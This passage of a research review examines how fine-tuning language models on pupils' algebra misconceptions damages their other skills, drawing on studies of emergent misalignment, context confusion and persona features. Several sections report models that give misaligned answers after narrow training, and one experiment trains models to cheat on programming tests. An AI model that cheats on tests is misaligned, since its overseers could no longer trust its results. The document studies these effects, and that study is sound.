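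Another of Sheikh's results may be more relevant. He taught the model an efficient way to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7, a task it could not previously do within the length allowed. Harsh later training wiped out this new skill whether or not the model had seen repeated solutions. Llama-3.1-8B needed 2,000 examples of each type to reach 90% on the equations, which suggests that some of its algebra was similarly new. If so, almost any harsh training might have damaged that algebra, with or without errors.

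The comparison is limited because Sheikh used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, and because none of his later training contradicted the mathematics. Fragility could make the algebra losses larger, but it doesn't explain which mistakes the model makes once the skill has failed.

### Sorting the wrong answers

Sorting the wrong solutions by their first mistake would be simple and would settle most of this. The models write out their working, so a program can find the first line that doesn't follow from the one before and check which of the 19 listed rules, if any, would produce it. For M1 there would be about 2,150 wrong solutions to sort after 100 examples and 4,800 after 3,200. If most of them contain the M1 step, or M16, the error has spread, but if they contain miscellaneous slips and unfinished work, the model's algebra has deteriorated.

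Other studies of mathematical training have classified errors in similar ways, which can reveal changes that don't show in an average score. In the study by Misra and colleagues, two researchers sorted 601 wrong solutions by hand and placed 93.51% of them in one or more of six categories, such as using the wrong operation or leaving out a step. *LEMMA* (2025) compared errors before and after fine-tuning and found that ordinary fine-tuning raised overall accuracy but made some kinds of error more common, including the use of a wrong formula.

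With 19 rules, some random slips will match one by coincidence, so the test equations should be ones on which the rules give different results. Chen and colleagues' MALRULELIB program has a related safeguard, which constrains the numbers in each problem so that the intended mal-rule has an effect. The same sorting is needed for the model before the error training and for a control model trained on correct solutions to the same equations. If the control loses as much accuracy and makes the same kinds of mistake, the errors in the data are not the cause.

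Sorting can't show whether a lost skill still exists inside the model. To test this, researchers could adapt Zheng and colleagues' method by briefly retraining the M1 model on correct T2 solutions and then testing it on T14. If accuracy on T14 returned quickly, that would suggest the model had kept the skill, unless a Llama model without the original algebra training improved just as fast. The "recovery" that Sonkar and colleagues report is different because they added correct examples alongside the erroneous ones, which may have prevented the loss instead of reversing it.

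## Why does the error not stay with the problems it was taught on?

Fine-tuning changed the M1 model's answers to types of equations that were not in the training data, whether the model was misapplying a rule or had lost some of its ability to do algebra. This is less surprising given that the training loss does not constrain its answers to those equations, and that the same parameters produce its answers to all the equations. Some researchers think how far the effect spreads depends on how similarly the model represents two questions internally, while others think it depends on the "persona" the model had during training. Nearly all the evidence comes from behaviours other than algebra, so it applies to the algebra results only by analogy.

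### What the loss leaves open

In the error-only runs, the loss covers only problems of applicable types, so it doesn't directly constrain the model's answers to other problems. Two models that give the training solutions the same probabilities have the same loss, even if both make the M1 mistake on brackets but one solves everything else correctly and the other gets everything else wrong.

Even a conspicuous cue in every training example may not confine the error to prompts that contain the cue. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice. In one run, every conversation began with the sentence "The session number is 849172." The model then gave misaligned answers to general questions 57.1% of the time with that sentence, and 48.8% of the time with a different instruction or none. Because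 every training example had the sentence, the data fit both "give bad answers after this number" and "give bad answers". A stranger cue, which told the model that it was a homunculus, confined the error more, with rates of 67.0% when the cue was present and 27.7% when it was not.

The open loss explains why an error can spread but not why it does. The model starts out solving the non-applicable equations correctly, and getting them wrong would not lower the loss. If one set of parameters handled brackets and a separate set handled everything else, training on brackets would not change how the model solves the other equations.

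Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution of this kind. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping to find a run that fitted the advice better than another run but also behaved better on other questions. They found gaps of 16 to 17 points out of 100 with 24 test questions, but the largest gaps were only 1.5 to 4.1 points with 200 or more, so most of the apparent advantage had been noise. All the runs used the same data and starting model, so a narrow solution may exist that none of these schedules would reach.

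### One change to the weights, two inputs

The error spreads to other problems because the model uses the same parameters to answer them. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2026) explains this with a single linear layer, which multiplies an input vector by a matrix of weights. The vector is a long list of numbers that the model computes from the words of a question to represent it.

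Take two questions with representations *h* and *h′*, both of length 1. Their cosine similarity *h*ᵀ*h′* is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Suppose it is 0.9. Training on the first question is meant to shift its output by a vector *s*, also of length 1. The smallest change to the weights that does this is Δ*W* = *sh*ᵀ, which has size 1. The effect on the other question is

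$$\Delta W\,h' = s\,(h^\top h') = 0.9\,s$$

So the second question receives 90% of the shift, although it was not in the training data.

A different change to the weights would shift the first output by *s* and leave the second exactly where it was:

$$\Delta W^{*}=\frac{s\,(h-0.9\,h')^\top}{1-0.81},\qquad \lVert\Delta W^{*}\rVert=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-0.81}}\approx 2.3$$

This change is 2.3 times as large. At a cosine of 0.5 the factor would be only 1.15, and at 0.99 it would be 7.1. The more similar the model's representations of two questions are, the more the weights have to change for the model to treat them differently.

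The form of the updates is a bigger obstacle than the size. In this layer, every update from training on *h* alone is some vector times *h*ᵀ, so no number of these updates can produce the term in *h′* that the narrow solution needs. That term can appear only if the training data also contains *h′*, or questions like it, with the answers the model should keep giving.

This illustration is too simple to serve as a model of Llama. A language model has dozens of layers with non-linear steps between them, and training changes the representations as well as the weights. A shift in the output also won't change the answer if the correct answer was far enough ahead of the alternatives.

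The shift *s* matters as well as the inputs. A layer usually has to represent many more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features overlap. Researchers call this superposition. An account by Minegishi and colleagues, presented at the ACL conference in 2026, uses it to explain emergent misalignment: training that strengthens one feature also strengthens others whose directions lie nearby, including harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues summarise its evidence as a similarity between the training data, responses included, and a harmful direction inside the model. In the linear example, if *v* is the direction of some other feature, the change in that feature on the second question is

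$$v^\top\Delta W\,h'=(v^\top s)\,(h^\top h')$$

One factor measures how close the unwanted feature is to the trained one, and the other measures how close the new question is to the trained question. The side effect is large only when both are close.

### Good answers that spread to the wrong questions

Bakman and colleagues tested this with answers that were good in the training data. A researcher who asks whether to keep the raw recordings from a wildlife survey should be told that they may be useful later, but following the same advice with recordings from people's homes would breach their privacy. Bakman and colleagues use the term "context confusion" for when a model carries a behaviour from a context where it is right to a similar one where it is wrong.

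They built three pairs of contexts, each with 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test questions. The privacy pair went from research data to personal data, and a second pair went from choosing farm animals by sex to equality between men and women. The third went from factual accounts of dangerous acts, such as animals jumping off cliffs, to safety advice for people. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the questions, and another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored the answers from 0 to 100 for misalignment. A score of 70 or more counted as misaligned. The table gives the share of misaligned answers before and after training, averaged over three runs:

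| Model | Gender equality | Privacy | Physical safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6% → 34.4% | 1.0% → 11.9% | 6.9% → 18.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6% → 29.2% | 0.2% → 15.3% | 6.3% → 17.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0% → 43.6% | 2.4% → 31.2% | 25.8% → 31.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4% → 51.1% | 2.2% → 28.2% | 20.9% → 27.2% |

The damage stayed mostly within each pair. Training on farm animals raised the rate for privacy by less than 7 points in every model, and no model exceeded 2% on the standard questions for emergent misalignment. The spread was limited, but it did cross from animals to people, where a person would have expected it to stop.

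The test questions were designed to resemble the training questions, so shared wording could explain why the error spread to them. To check this, Bakman and colleagues had a model reword the test questions and, in one version, remove the 20 words that did most to trigger the trained answers. In the privacy test, this lowered the rates, especially for the Llama models, but the rates stayed well above those of the untrained models. In the safety test, rewording had little consistent effect. The error therefore seems to spread partly through similarities in what is asked and how, as well as in vocabulary.

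The effect also appeared with examples from Dolly, a public instruction-tuning dataset. Bakman and colleagues selected 391 harmless questions that ask for a choice, such as which vehicle to avoid if you're worried about a flat tyre. Models trained on these became more willing to choose between groups of job applicants than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples.

### Do the representations really move together?

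Bakman and colleagues measured how training shifted the model's internal representation of each question by subtracting the representation at the question's last token before training from the one after. Before training, the representations of a training question and a test question were almost as similar as those of two training questions. The shifts of training and test questions were also much more similar than the shifts of training and unrelated questions. The linear example predicts this pattern, but similar shifts alone don't prove that the shifts cause the bad answers.

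The researchers addressed that with two interventions. In the first, they steered the untrained model by adding the average shift of the training questions to its representations of the test questions. The model began to give misaligned answers, far more often than when they added a random vector. In the second, they made the training and test questions less alike during training by subtracting a multiple of the test questions' average representation from every token of the training questions. This substantially reduced misalignment in most settings.

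The second result is the most direct evidence that similarity causes the transfer, but the model also learned the intended behaviour less well, which could account for some of the improvement. With the subtraction, the loss on the training answers fell from 3.99 to 1.32, whereas ordinary training reached 0.94. Subtracting an unrelated vector, and stopping ordinary training at a loss of 1.32, would show how much of the improvement this explains.

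Zhang and colleagues found a similar relationship in emergent misalignment, using Qwen models with 32 billion parameters. They reconstructed the shifts of test questions from the main directions in which the training questions had shifted. With 128 directions, the reconstructed and actual shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9. Test questions whose original representations overlapped more with those of the training questions also shifted in more similar ways. At a middle layer, this overlap explained 84% of the variation, compared with about 3% when random directions replaced those of the training data. At the last layer, it explained only 26%.

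### Predicting the spread from distance

If similarity governs the spread, we should be able to predict before training which questions a model will answer badly afterwards. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tried to do this with 12 combinations of model and dataset, using six models of 14 to 32 billion parameters. The datasets consisted of insecure code or bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports.

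After training, the models tended to give worse answers to requests that were closer to the training data. The researchers tested this with 822 requests that people had made to chatbots. They averaged the untrained model's representations of the training questions to find the centre of the data, then measured each request's distance from that centre as 1 minus the cosine similarity. Another model scored the answers for "evilness" from 0 to 100. The Spearman correlation between distance and evilness, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, averaged −0.73. Before training it was −0.07, so the nearby requests were not simply more provocative to begin with.

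The figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Li and colleagues grouped the requests by distance, up to 20 at a time, and correlated the group averages, which removes much of the scatter between individual requests. They also reported the result from the best layer for each setting, though the correlation appeared across many layers. For the three sets of bad advice, the nearby requests were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to say something harmful. For insecure code, the nearby requests were not more open-ended, and distance still predicted the answers.

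Distance from the training data also predicts harmfulness poorly at a finer scale. When Li and colleagues reworded a question or added random tokens to the end of it, the harmfulness of the answers changed a great deal, but its correlation with distance was only between −0.23 and +0.07. A direction that they fitted to the trained models' scores had a stronger correlation, at 0.33 to 0.75. So the direction in which a question differs from the training data seems to matter, as well as how far away it is.

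The form of the data also made a large difference. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks, with the same content inside a function, and turned insecure code into ordinary requests for advice. The rate of misalignment was on average 52.5% lower with the code format than with the advice format. The distance account predicts this, because the test questions were also conversational.

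### The goblins and the default persona

A case from ChatGPT suggests a different explanation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins frequently. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company traced the habit to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses.

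During training, OpenAI had scored answers for how well they fitted the Nerdy personality, and in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, answers that mentioned such creatures tended to score higher. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions in answers without those instructions rose by nearly the same proportion as in answers with them, though from a lower starting point. Some of the spread may have come simply from OpenAI reusing its models' answers as training data. It later found many mentions of goblins in the data for GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did.

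Zhao and colleagues designed an experiment based on the goblins. They suppose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant that answers when nobody gives it special instructions, and that this persona still influences its answers when it plays another role. If so, training in a context close to the default should change the persona that all roles share and so affect every context, while training in a context far from the default should mostly change the role the model plays there.

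A context here is a system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a user's question. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with the user's wrong answers, and cheating on programming tests. They used 15 system prompts for each behaviour, which makes 120 trained models, and tested each model under its own prompt and the others. They define narrowness as

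$$\Delta(s_{tr})=B(s_{tr};s_{tr})-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}B(s;s_{tr})$$

where *B*(*s*; *s_tr*) is the rate of the behaviour under prompt *s* after training under prompt *s_tr*, and *S* is the set of other prompts, excluding any that ask for the behaviour. For brief reasoning, they used the relative saving in tokens instead. A model that mentions goblins in 60% of answers under its training prompt and in 50% elsewhere has a narrowness of 10 points.

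Zhao and colleagues measured a prompt's distance from the default by running the untrained model on 10,000 web texts with and without the prompt and comparing its average representations. Greater distance went with greater narrowness, with an average correlation over the four behaviours of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. The paper's abstract mistakenly states the reverse, relating narrowness to *similarity* with the default. A correlation of 0.59 leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained, and Zhao and colleagues present the distance as a way to rank contexts, not to calculate how far a behaviour will spread.

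They then looked for the trained behaviour inside the models by activation patching, which replaces part of a trained model's internal state with the corresponding part of the untrained model's. If the behaviour weakens, the replaced part was helping to produce it. Patching the tokens of the system prompt had the larger effect in models with narrow behaviour, while in models with broad behaviour, patching the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn did. Those tokens are the same in every context. In a model that had learned to cheat under "You are a helpful assistant", patching them at one middle layer lowered the cheating rate from 72% to 46%.

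The error spread more when the prompt it was taught under was closer to the model's default. Zhao and colleagues first trained Qwen to answer under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no prompt, using web texts unrelated to the later tasks. This reduced the prompt's distance from the default from 0.0221 to 0.0014. When they then taught the model to cheat on programming tests under the mentor prompt, narrowness was −0.1 points, compared with 18.5 without the earlier training. For goblins, the reduction was much smaller, from 61.9 to 51.3. Training Qwen to answer under the mentor prompt like other characters, such as an angel or an amnesiac, also reduced narrowness in most cases. The effects didn't follow the distances exactly, so closeness to the default is probably not the only influence.

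### Are these different explanations?

Persona explanations have a longer history in work on emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, compared models' internal representations before and after narrow training and found several "misaligned persona" features, including one for a toxic persona. On this view, training on insecure code teaches the model to act like the sort of character who would write it.

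Li and colleagues dispute this. If the trained model had simply become an evil character, they reason, it should resemble an ordinary model told to be evil. They compared the two on four models. The average correlation between distance and harmful answers was −0.745 for models trained on insecure code, −0.082 for models with an evil system prompt, and +0.429 for models given eight examples of evil answers in the prompt.

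Individual models differ a good deal from the averages. With the evil prompt, the correlation was +0.693 for Google's Gemma and −0.663 for Olmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Olmo's correlation after training was slightly weaker, at −0.645. A character acquired in training might also show most strongly on requests similar to the training data. The comparison is good evidence against a complete switch to an evil persona, which would affect all requests alike, but it doesn't rule out persona features that respond more to some requests than to others.

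Researchers also disagree about whether different kinds of bad training data change the model in the same way, as they should if each one strengthens the same persona. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* found highly similar changes to the weights across several narrow tasks. Li and colleagues found similarity between some datasets but not others. In Olmo, the direction that separates misaligned from aligned answers was similar after training on medical and on financial advice, with a cosine of 0.77, but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. Bakman and colleagues also found nearly perpendicular directions for their three domains.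 A common direction may therefore depend on the datasets having a similar form.

All these internal measurements call for some caution. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a handful of good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but most of the effect went away when the researchers evened out a difference in length between the good and bad answers. The paper also finds only limited evidence that emergent misalignment leaves a stable mark inside a model. Domingues and colleagues describe the reason for the broad spread as contested.

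The persona hierarchy is less exposed to Li and colleagues' criticism, because it doesn't say that training creates an evil character. It may also be closer to the distance account than its name suggests. Zhao and colleagues measure a persona by averaging representations, and compare personas by cosine distance, much as Li and colleagues compare questions. Suppose that each context's vector is the default vector plus a deviation *uᵢ*, and that the deviations of different contexts are perpendicular. The squared distance between contexts *i* and *j* is then

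$$\lVert u_i-u_j\rVert^2=\lVert u_i\rVert^2+\lVert u_j\rVert^2$$

A context close to the default has a small *uᵢ* and is therefore closer, on average, to all the others. Similarity alone would make behaviour learned there spread more widely, even without a hierarchy. The patching results suggest that the shared tokens have a special role, but the same might be true in any system where all contexts contain the same tokens.

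The two accounts make different predictions about roles that are far from the default but close to each other, such as two kinds of pirate. Similarity predicts that a habit learned in one pirate role will appear in the other, while the persona hierarchy predicts that it will mostly remain in the first. Zhao and colleagues tested every trained model under many prompts, so their data could show whether the distance between two contexts predicts transfer better than the distance from the default does.

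### What each account predicts for algebra

A language model probably represents the 16 equation types very similarly, because they are all short linear equations in one unknown with a worked solution in the same style. If the cosine between a bracket equation and one without a bracket is close to 1, training on brackets will shift both by nearly the same amount, and separating them will take a large change to the weights. The distance account therefore predicts heavy damage across all the types, which is what happened with M1. It also predicts much less damage on unrelated material such as history questions, though a test of this would need to control for the effects of additional training.

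In the linear example, the shift *s* spreads, but it has no obvious meaning on an equation without brackets. It makes the output more like an M1 line even though M1 cannot apply to that equation, so the result could be a malformed line or some other slip. Similarity can therefore cause damage without spreading the misconception, as in the early M1 runs.

The shift can also explain why different mistakes on the same equations might do different amounts of damage. M2 and M6 have nearly the same training questions, but CA_NA ended almost nine points lower with M2 than with M6. If that gap is more than chance, the distance between questions can't explain it, because the distances hardly differ. The direction of the change would then have to matter, as it does in the superposition account.

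One detail of the data is harder to fit in. A student who makes the M1 mistake on 3x = 2(4x + 5) gets 3x = 4x + 7 and then solves that correctly. This intermediate equation is of type T7, and the library solves T7 equations by way of T2 and T1. Many erroneous solutions therefore contain *correct* practice on simpler types, which ought to protect them. Yet CA_NA for M1 fell to 19.8% over 12 non-applicable types. Even if the model got everything wrong on the other nine, its average on T1, T2 and T7 can't have been above 79%:

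$$\frac{12\times 19.8\%}{3}\approx 79\%$$

These are among the simplest equations in the library, and the model had seen 2,000 correct solutions of each. Perhaps practice on an equation in the middle of a solution doesn't carry over well to the same equation posed as a fresh question, because the model represents the two differently. The published averages can't show whether the model did better on these three types than on the rest.

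The persona hierarchy predicts less about equation types, because it concerns standing instructions. Unless the instructions change with the type of equation, all 16 types belong to the same context. It does predict that M1 will spread to other system prompts if the model learns it under the default one. Training under an unusual prompt, such as "You are Tom, who is 13 and finds algebra hard", should confine more of the damage to that role. But the model still has to solve equations without brackets as Tom. If it got nearly everything wrong as Tom and nearly everything right otherwise, it would be narrow by Zhao and colleagues' measure but would fail the condition on CA_NA, which requires the error to be limited to certain equations within one role.

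A broader version of the persona idea is that erroneous solutions teach the model to act like a weak pupil. If so, it should also do worse in other school subjects, by more than the additional training alone would cause. The biology experiment with pupils' replies gives this some support, since the model lost accuracy on general tests and recovered part of it when those replies were set apart with markers. If the distance account is right, the losses should instead be concentrated on questions that look like equations.

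An easier way to test the distance account is to use the model from before the error training. Researchers could rank the equation types by their distance from the M1 training problems in that model, then compare the ranking with the accuracy lost on each type. The 15 misconceptions that leave some types unaffected would provide 15 such rankings. The experiments have already produced the accuracy for each type, because CA_NA is an average of those figures. However, the types may all be so close to the training problems that the ranking is mostly noise.

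## What changes when the training shows the steps, or several errors at once?

To hold only one misconception, a model has to learn from its training data at which step of a solution the error occurs and to which types of problem it applies. M2, for example, occurs when the pupil expands a bracket, and it applies to types T9 and T12. In the error-only runs on M1, Llama-3.1-8B learned the step but not the types. It made the mistake reliably but also lost most of its accuracy on other equations.

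Liu and colleagues made two changes to the training that help separate these problems. They removed the steps from the solutions, and they trained a single model on ten misconceptions at once.

### Final answers without the working

A model trained without working sees only the equation and the final answer. For misconception M8, where the pupil multiplies only the constant, it sees 3x = 2(4x + 5) and x = −10. None of the three models learned the misconceptions this way. The student models' MA stayed at roughly 15% to 25% with up to 1,600 examples. The tutor models' MA stayed below 30% with up to 800 examples of each misconception. MA for M3, M5 and M8 stayed below 1%.

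M5 is a poor test, because Llama hardly learned it from solutions with steps either. M8 is a better test, because its MA was above 90% in runs that included the steps and some correct examples. Liu and colleagues conclude that the steps are essential, because without them a model can't learn where the error enters the solution.

Two different errors can give the same answer to the bracket equation. A pupil with M8 writes 3x = 4x + 10, then −x = 10, then x = −10. Another pupil might expand the bracket correctly, get to −5x = 10, and then drop the 5 instead of dividing by it, which also gives x = −10. The pupil with M8 will go wrong only on equations with brackets, while the other will go wrong on almost any equation. A model that attributes −10 to the wrong step will therefore also misjudge which types of problem the pupil will get wrong.

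But more examples remove most of this ambiguity. For example, on 6x = 2(4x + 5), M8 gives x = 5, while dropping the coefficient gives x = −10. Over 1,600 equations, hardly any simple rule except M8 would fit all the answers, so the models must have failed either to infer the rule or to apply it.

Models can sometimes infer a rule from much less. Chen and colleagues showed models one wrong answer from their MALRULELIB collection and asked what the same pupil would answer to another problem of the same form. Qwen3-4B predicted the pupil's answer 61.1% of the time without seeing any working, and slightly less often (55.7%) with it. Seeing the working helped the other two models: Llama-3.1-8B rose from 25.3% to 43.6%, and Phi-4-mini from 26.7% to 42.5%. Many of these problems are simpler than an equation with a bracket, but Qwen's result is still evidence against the idea that an answer alone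 completely hides the rule.

### What the working adds to the training signal

The training loss suggests why the working helps. Call the three lines of the M8 solution ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃, and the equation *p*. The log-probability that training tries to raise is then a sum with one term for each line:

$$\log P(\ell_1\mid p)+\log P(\ell_2\mid p,\ell_1)+\log P(\ell_3\mid p,\ell_1,\ell_2)$$

The model has already had thousands of correct solutions, so it gives a high probability to ℓ₂ and ℓ₃, which follow correctly from the lines before them. Only ℓ₁, the line 3x = 4x + 10, is unlikely. If *z* is the score that the model gives to a token and *P* is the resulting probability, then

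$$\frac{\partial \log P}{\partial z}=1-P$$

Training therefore pushes a token's score up with a strength of 0.99 if the token had a probability of 1%, and 0.01 if it had a probability of 99%. Nearly all of the push falls on the wrong line. When the training shows only the final answer, there is only one term, and training on it makes −10 more likely without favouring any particular way of getting there.

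The failure may have a simpler explanation. A model that answers at once has to do the whole calculation internally. It might have learned that only the constant gets multiplied and still be unable to get from 3x = 2(4x + 5) to −10 without writing out the steps. MA would then be close to zero even though the model had learned the rule.

The scores of 15% to 25% would fit this explanation. M20, which leaves out the final division, applies to all 16 types. On T1 it only requires the model to copy a number, and on T2 and T3 only one sum or one product. A model that could do those three types without writing out the steps, but no others, would have an MA of 3/16, or about 19%. This is a guess, since the published averages don't show which types the models got right.

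Training the same models on *correct* final answers without working would test it. If they also failed on bracket equations, the results would be better evidence about mental arithmetic than about misconceptions. Liu and colleagues report no such control. Another useful test would be to prompt a model trained on wrong final answers without working to write out a solution. If it had learned M8, it should write 3x = 4x + 10.

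Whatever the reason for the failure, a model can learn from the working only where in a solution the error goes. Liu and colleagues write that the working lets a model tie an error to one operation instead of spreading it through the whole solution. That may be true within a solution, but the M1 runs all included the working, and the error still spread to other types of equation.

### Ten misconceptions in one model

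For a set *S* of misconceptions, Liu and colleagues require of a tutor model *T* that

$$\mathrm{MA}(T,M)\ge 90\%\ \text{ for every } M\in S,\qquad \mathrm{OCA}(T)\ge 90\%$$

The condition on OCA is stricter than the student model's condition on CA_NA. CA_NA leaves out the types where the misconception applies, but a tutor must also be able to solve those correctly when asked.

The researchers trained each of the three models on ten misconceptions together (M1, M2, M6, M8, M11, M12 and M19 to M22). As the number of examples of each misconception increased from 100 to 800, MA rose steadily. OCA also rose, from 93% to 98%, although the researchers had added no separate correct examples. The student models, trained on 5 to 80 examples of each misconception, kept a stable OCA but learned few of the mistakes. Even with 80 examples, only one misconception in ten had an MA above 90%.

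The tutor should be able to give, "when asked", either the correct answer to 3x = 2(4x + 5) or any of five different wrong ones, for M1, M2, M8, M19 and M20. The probabilities of these answers to any one prompt can't add up to more than 1, so if every request looked the same, no model could give each answer 90% of the time. The prompts must therefore have indicated which kind of answer to give, perhaps by naming the misconception, but Liu and colleagues' description of the experiments doesn't include the wording.

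The wording affects what the OCA figure means. If a request for a correct solution simply doesn't mention a misconception, an OCA of 98% shows how well the model solves equations when it isn't imitating a pupil. Neither condition then tests how well it solves the unaffected equations *as* a pupil with the misconception. If someone asked the tutor to answer as a pupil with M2, it could get 4x = 3 + 9 wrong and still meet both conditions, because MA for M2 covers only T9 and T12.

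Liu and colleagues say that the tutor model has no trade-off between learning errors and solving correctly. Their results support this for the model's own solutions, but not for the solutions it gives when playing a pupil. A fair comparison with the student models would measure the tutor's CA_NA under each misconception's prompt. A low score would mean that the tutor had learned when to stop playing a pupil, but not which problems the pupil's error applies to.

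### Why did the tutor keep its algebra?

Liu and colleagues hypothesize that a model trained on several kinds of error learns to distinguish correct from incorrect reasoning by contrasting the two, but none of their experiments isolates this effect.

The tutor also had more data. Its ten misconceptions, with 800 examples each, gave it 8,000 solutions and about 1,500 updates, compared with at most 3,200 solutions and 600 updates for a student model. More data can't be the whole explanation, because it made the student models worse. But it could explain why OCA *rose*, since most lines in a wrong solution are correct algebra, which gave the tutor a lot of extra practice.

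The prompts are a better candidate. If a student model's prompt names its misconception, the name is the same in every training example, and the model can ignore it at no cost. Zhao and colleagues' fixed session number had this problem, and it did little to confine the bad financial advice. With several misconceptions, ignoring the name becomes expensive. Suppose that half the examples of an equation continue with the M2 line and half with the M8 line. A model that ignores the name can do no better than give each line a probability of 1/2, for an average loss at that line of

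$$-\tfrac12\log\tfrac12-\tfrac12\log\tfrac12=\log 2\approx 0.69$$

A model that uses the name can bring this close to zero. Training on several errors therefore pushes the model to make its answers depend on the prompt, and a request for a correct solution may then not trigger the errors. This is also a kind of contrast, but between pupils, and the model could learn it without getting better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

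Without the training, models usually failed to apply a misconception even when the prompt described it and asked them to use it. In tests by Chen and colleagues, untrained Llama-3.1-8B gave the expected wrong answer 6.7% of the time, Phi-4-mini 9.3% and Qwen3-4B 17.4%.

The choice of misconceptions may also have protected the tutor, because M19 to M22 leave every step before the last correct. A pupil with M20 solves 3x = 2(4x + 5) by writing 3x = 8x + 10, then −5x = 10, then x = 10. The tutor was trained on 800 examples of each of these four misconceptions, which makes 3,200 solutions of this kind, or about 200 for each type if they were evenly spread. The M1, M2 and M8 solutions end with a correct last step. Together, the wrong solutions therefore contained correct versions of many steps, including the ones that other misconceptions alter, even though the researchers added no correct examples.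 The training data for a student model with M1 contained only problems with brackets.

The runs without working provide some evidence on these explanations. They used the same ten misconceptions, covering all 16 types, and presumably the same prompts, but they had no correct lines, and this time OCA fell. Varied errors and the prompts were evidently not enough to protect the model, which suggests that the correct lines matter. However, a model that has learned to reply with a bare number may also stop writing out its working when someone asks for a correct solution, and that alone could lower OCA.

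Leaving out M19 to M22 would be a more direct test. If a tutor trained only on the other six misconceptions still had an OCA of 98%, correct practice on all 16 types could not be the reason. To test the prompts, researchers could train a model on M8 alone with a prompt that names the misconception, then ask for correct solutions with a prompt that doesn't. If the model's accuracy stayed high, the protection wouldn't require training on several errors.

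### The records that schools have

Both sets of results make it hard to build such models from real pupils' work, which schools seldom record in full. Chen and colleagues point out that even ASSISTments, a learning platform that logs pupils' activity on a large scale, doesn't record their solutions.

Liu and colleagues also note that a class of 20 to 30 pupils can't supply enough examples of a rare misconception to train a tutor model, and they expect that researchers would have to pool data from many schools. Their results don't clearly support their conclusion that a tutor needs substantially more examples of each misconception than a student model does. Eighty examples were too few for nine of the tutor's ten misconceptions, but a student model trained on 100 examples of M1 gave the M1 answer less than 1% of the time.

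A public dataset from the education company Eedi shows how few real examples there can be of each misconception. According to Ross and Andreas, it has 1,857 multiple-choice questions, with misconception labels on 4,338 of the answer options. The labels cover 2,587 misconceptions, so each has fewer than two options on average. When more pupils choose the same option, the dataset gains no new equations or working.

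Ross and Andreas tried to make up for the missing steps by having a model reconstruct them. Llama-3.1-8B proposed wrong answers to each question, inferred a misconception that might explain each one, and then worked through the question as a pupil with that misconception would. If this led to the same wrong answer, the example got more weight in the training that followed. In the best version of the method, the model's accuracy at choosing the answer that matches a described misconception rose only from 40.8% to 44.4%. GPT-4.1 reached 66.3% without this training.

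The bracket equation also shows a weakness in the check. "Multiplies only the constant" and "drops the 5 instead of dividing by it" both give −10, so both explanations would pass. The check can confirm that a misconception would produce the answer, but not that the pupil had that misconception. A second answer from the same pupil, to 6x = 2(4x + 5), would distinguish the two explanations. For identifying a pupil's misconception, ten answers from one pupil could be more useful than one answer from each of ten pupils.

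A pupil's conversation with a tutor may reveal more of their reasoning than an answer does. Eedi's *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* describes a system in which a language model reads such a conversation and writes down the likely misconception. The system uses this description to find candidate misconceptions, and a language model ranks them to make the diagnosis. This could help label a pupil's mistakes, but a training set would still need worked solutions.

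## How much correct data is needed, and does the error survive it?

The tutor model kept its algebra skills without any separate correct examples, but the student models did not, so both algebra studies tried mixing correct solutions into the student models' training data. Judging by the published scores, this worked well and seems to have taken surprisingly little correct data. But some of the scores are too inconsistent to describe the same set of answers, so it is less certain what the correct examples taught the models.

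### The mixing experiment

For each misconception, Sonkar and colleagues fixed the number of erroneous solutions, $n_m$, at the amount that had brought MA above 90% in the error-only runs. They then added $n_c$ correct solutions and trained the model on the mixture. They list correct-to-error ratios of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Liu and colleagues used the same design with the smallest sufficient $n_m$, and extended it from Llama-3.1-8B to Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-4B.

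A ratio of 0.25 means one correct solution for every four wrong ones, so a fifth of the mixture is correct, not the 25% that Liu and colleagues mention. For a misconception that needs 800 wrong solutions, the runs would look like this, assuming the same batches of 16 and three passes through the data as before:

| Correct-to-error ratio | Wrong solutions | Correct solutions | Correct share of mixture | Updates |
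|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 0 | 0% | 150 |
| 0.25 | 800 | 200 | 20% | about 190 |
| 0.5 | 800 | 400 | 33% | 225 |
| 1.0 | 800 | 800 | 50% | 300 |

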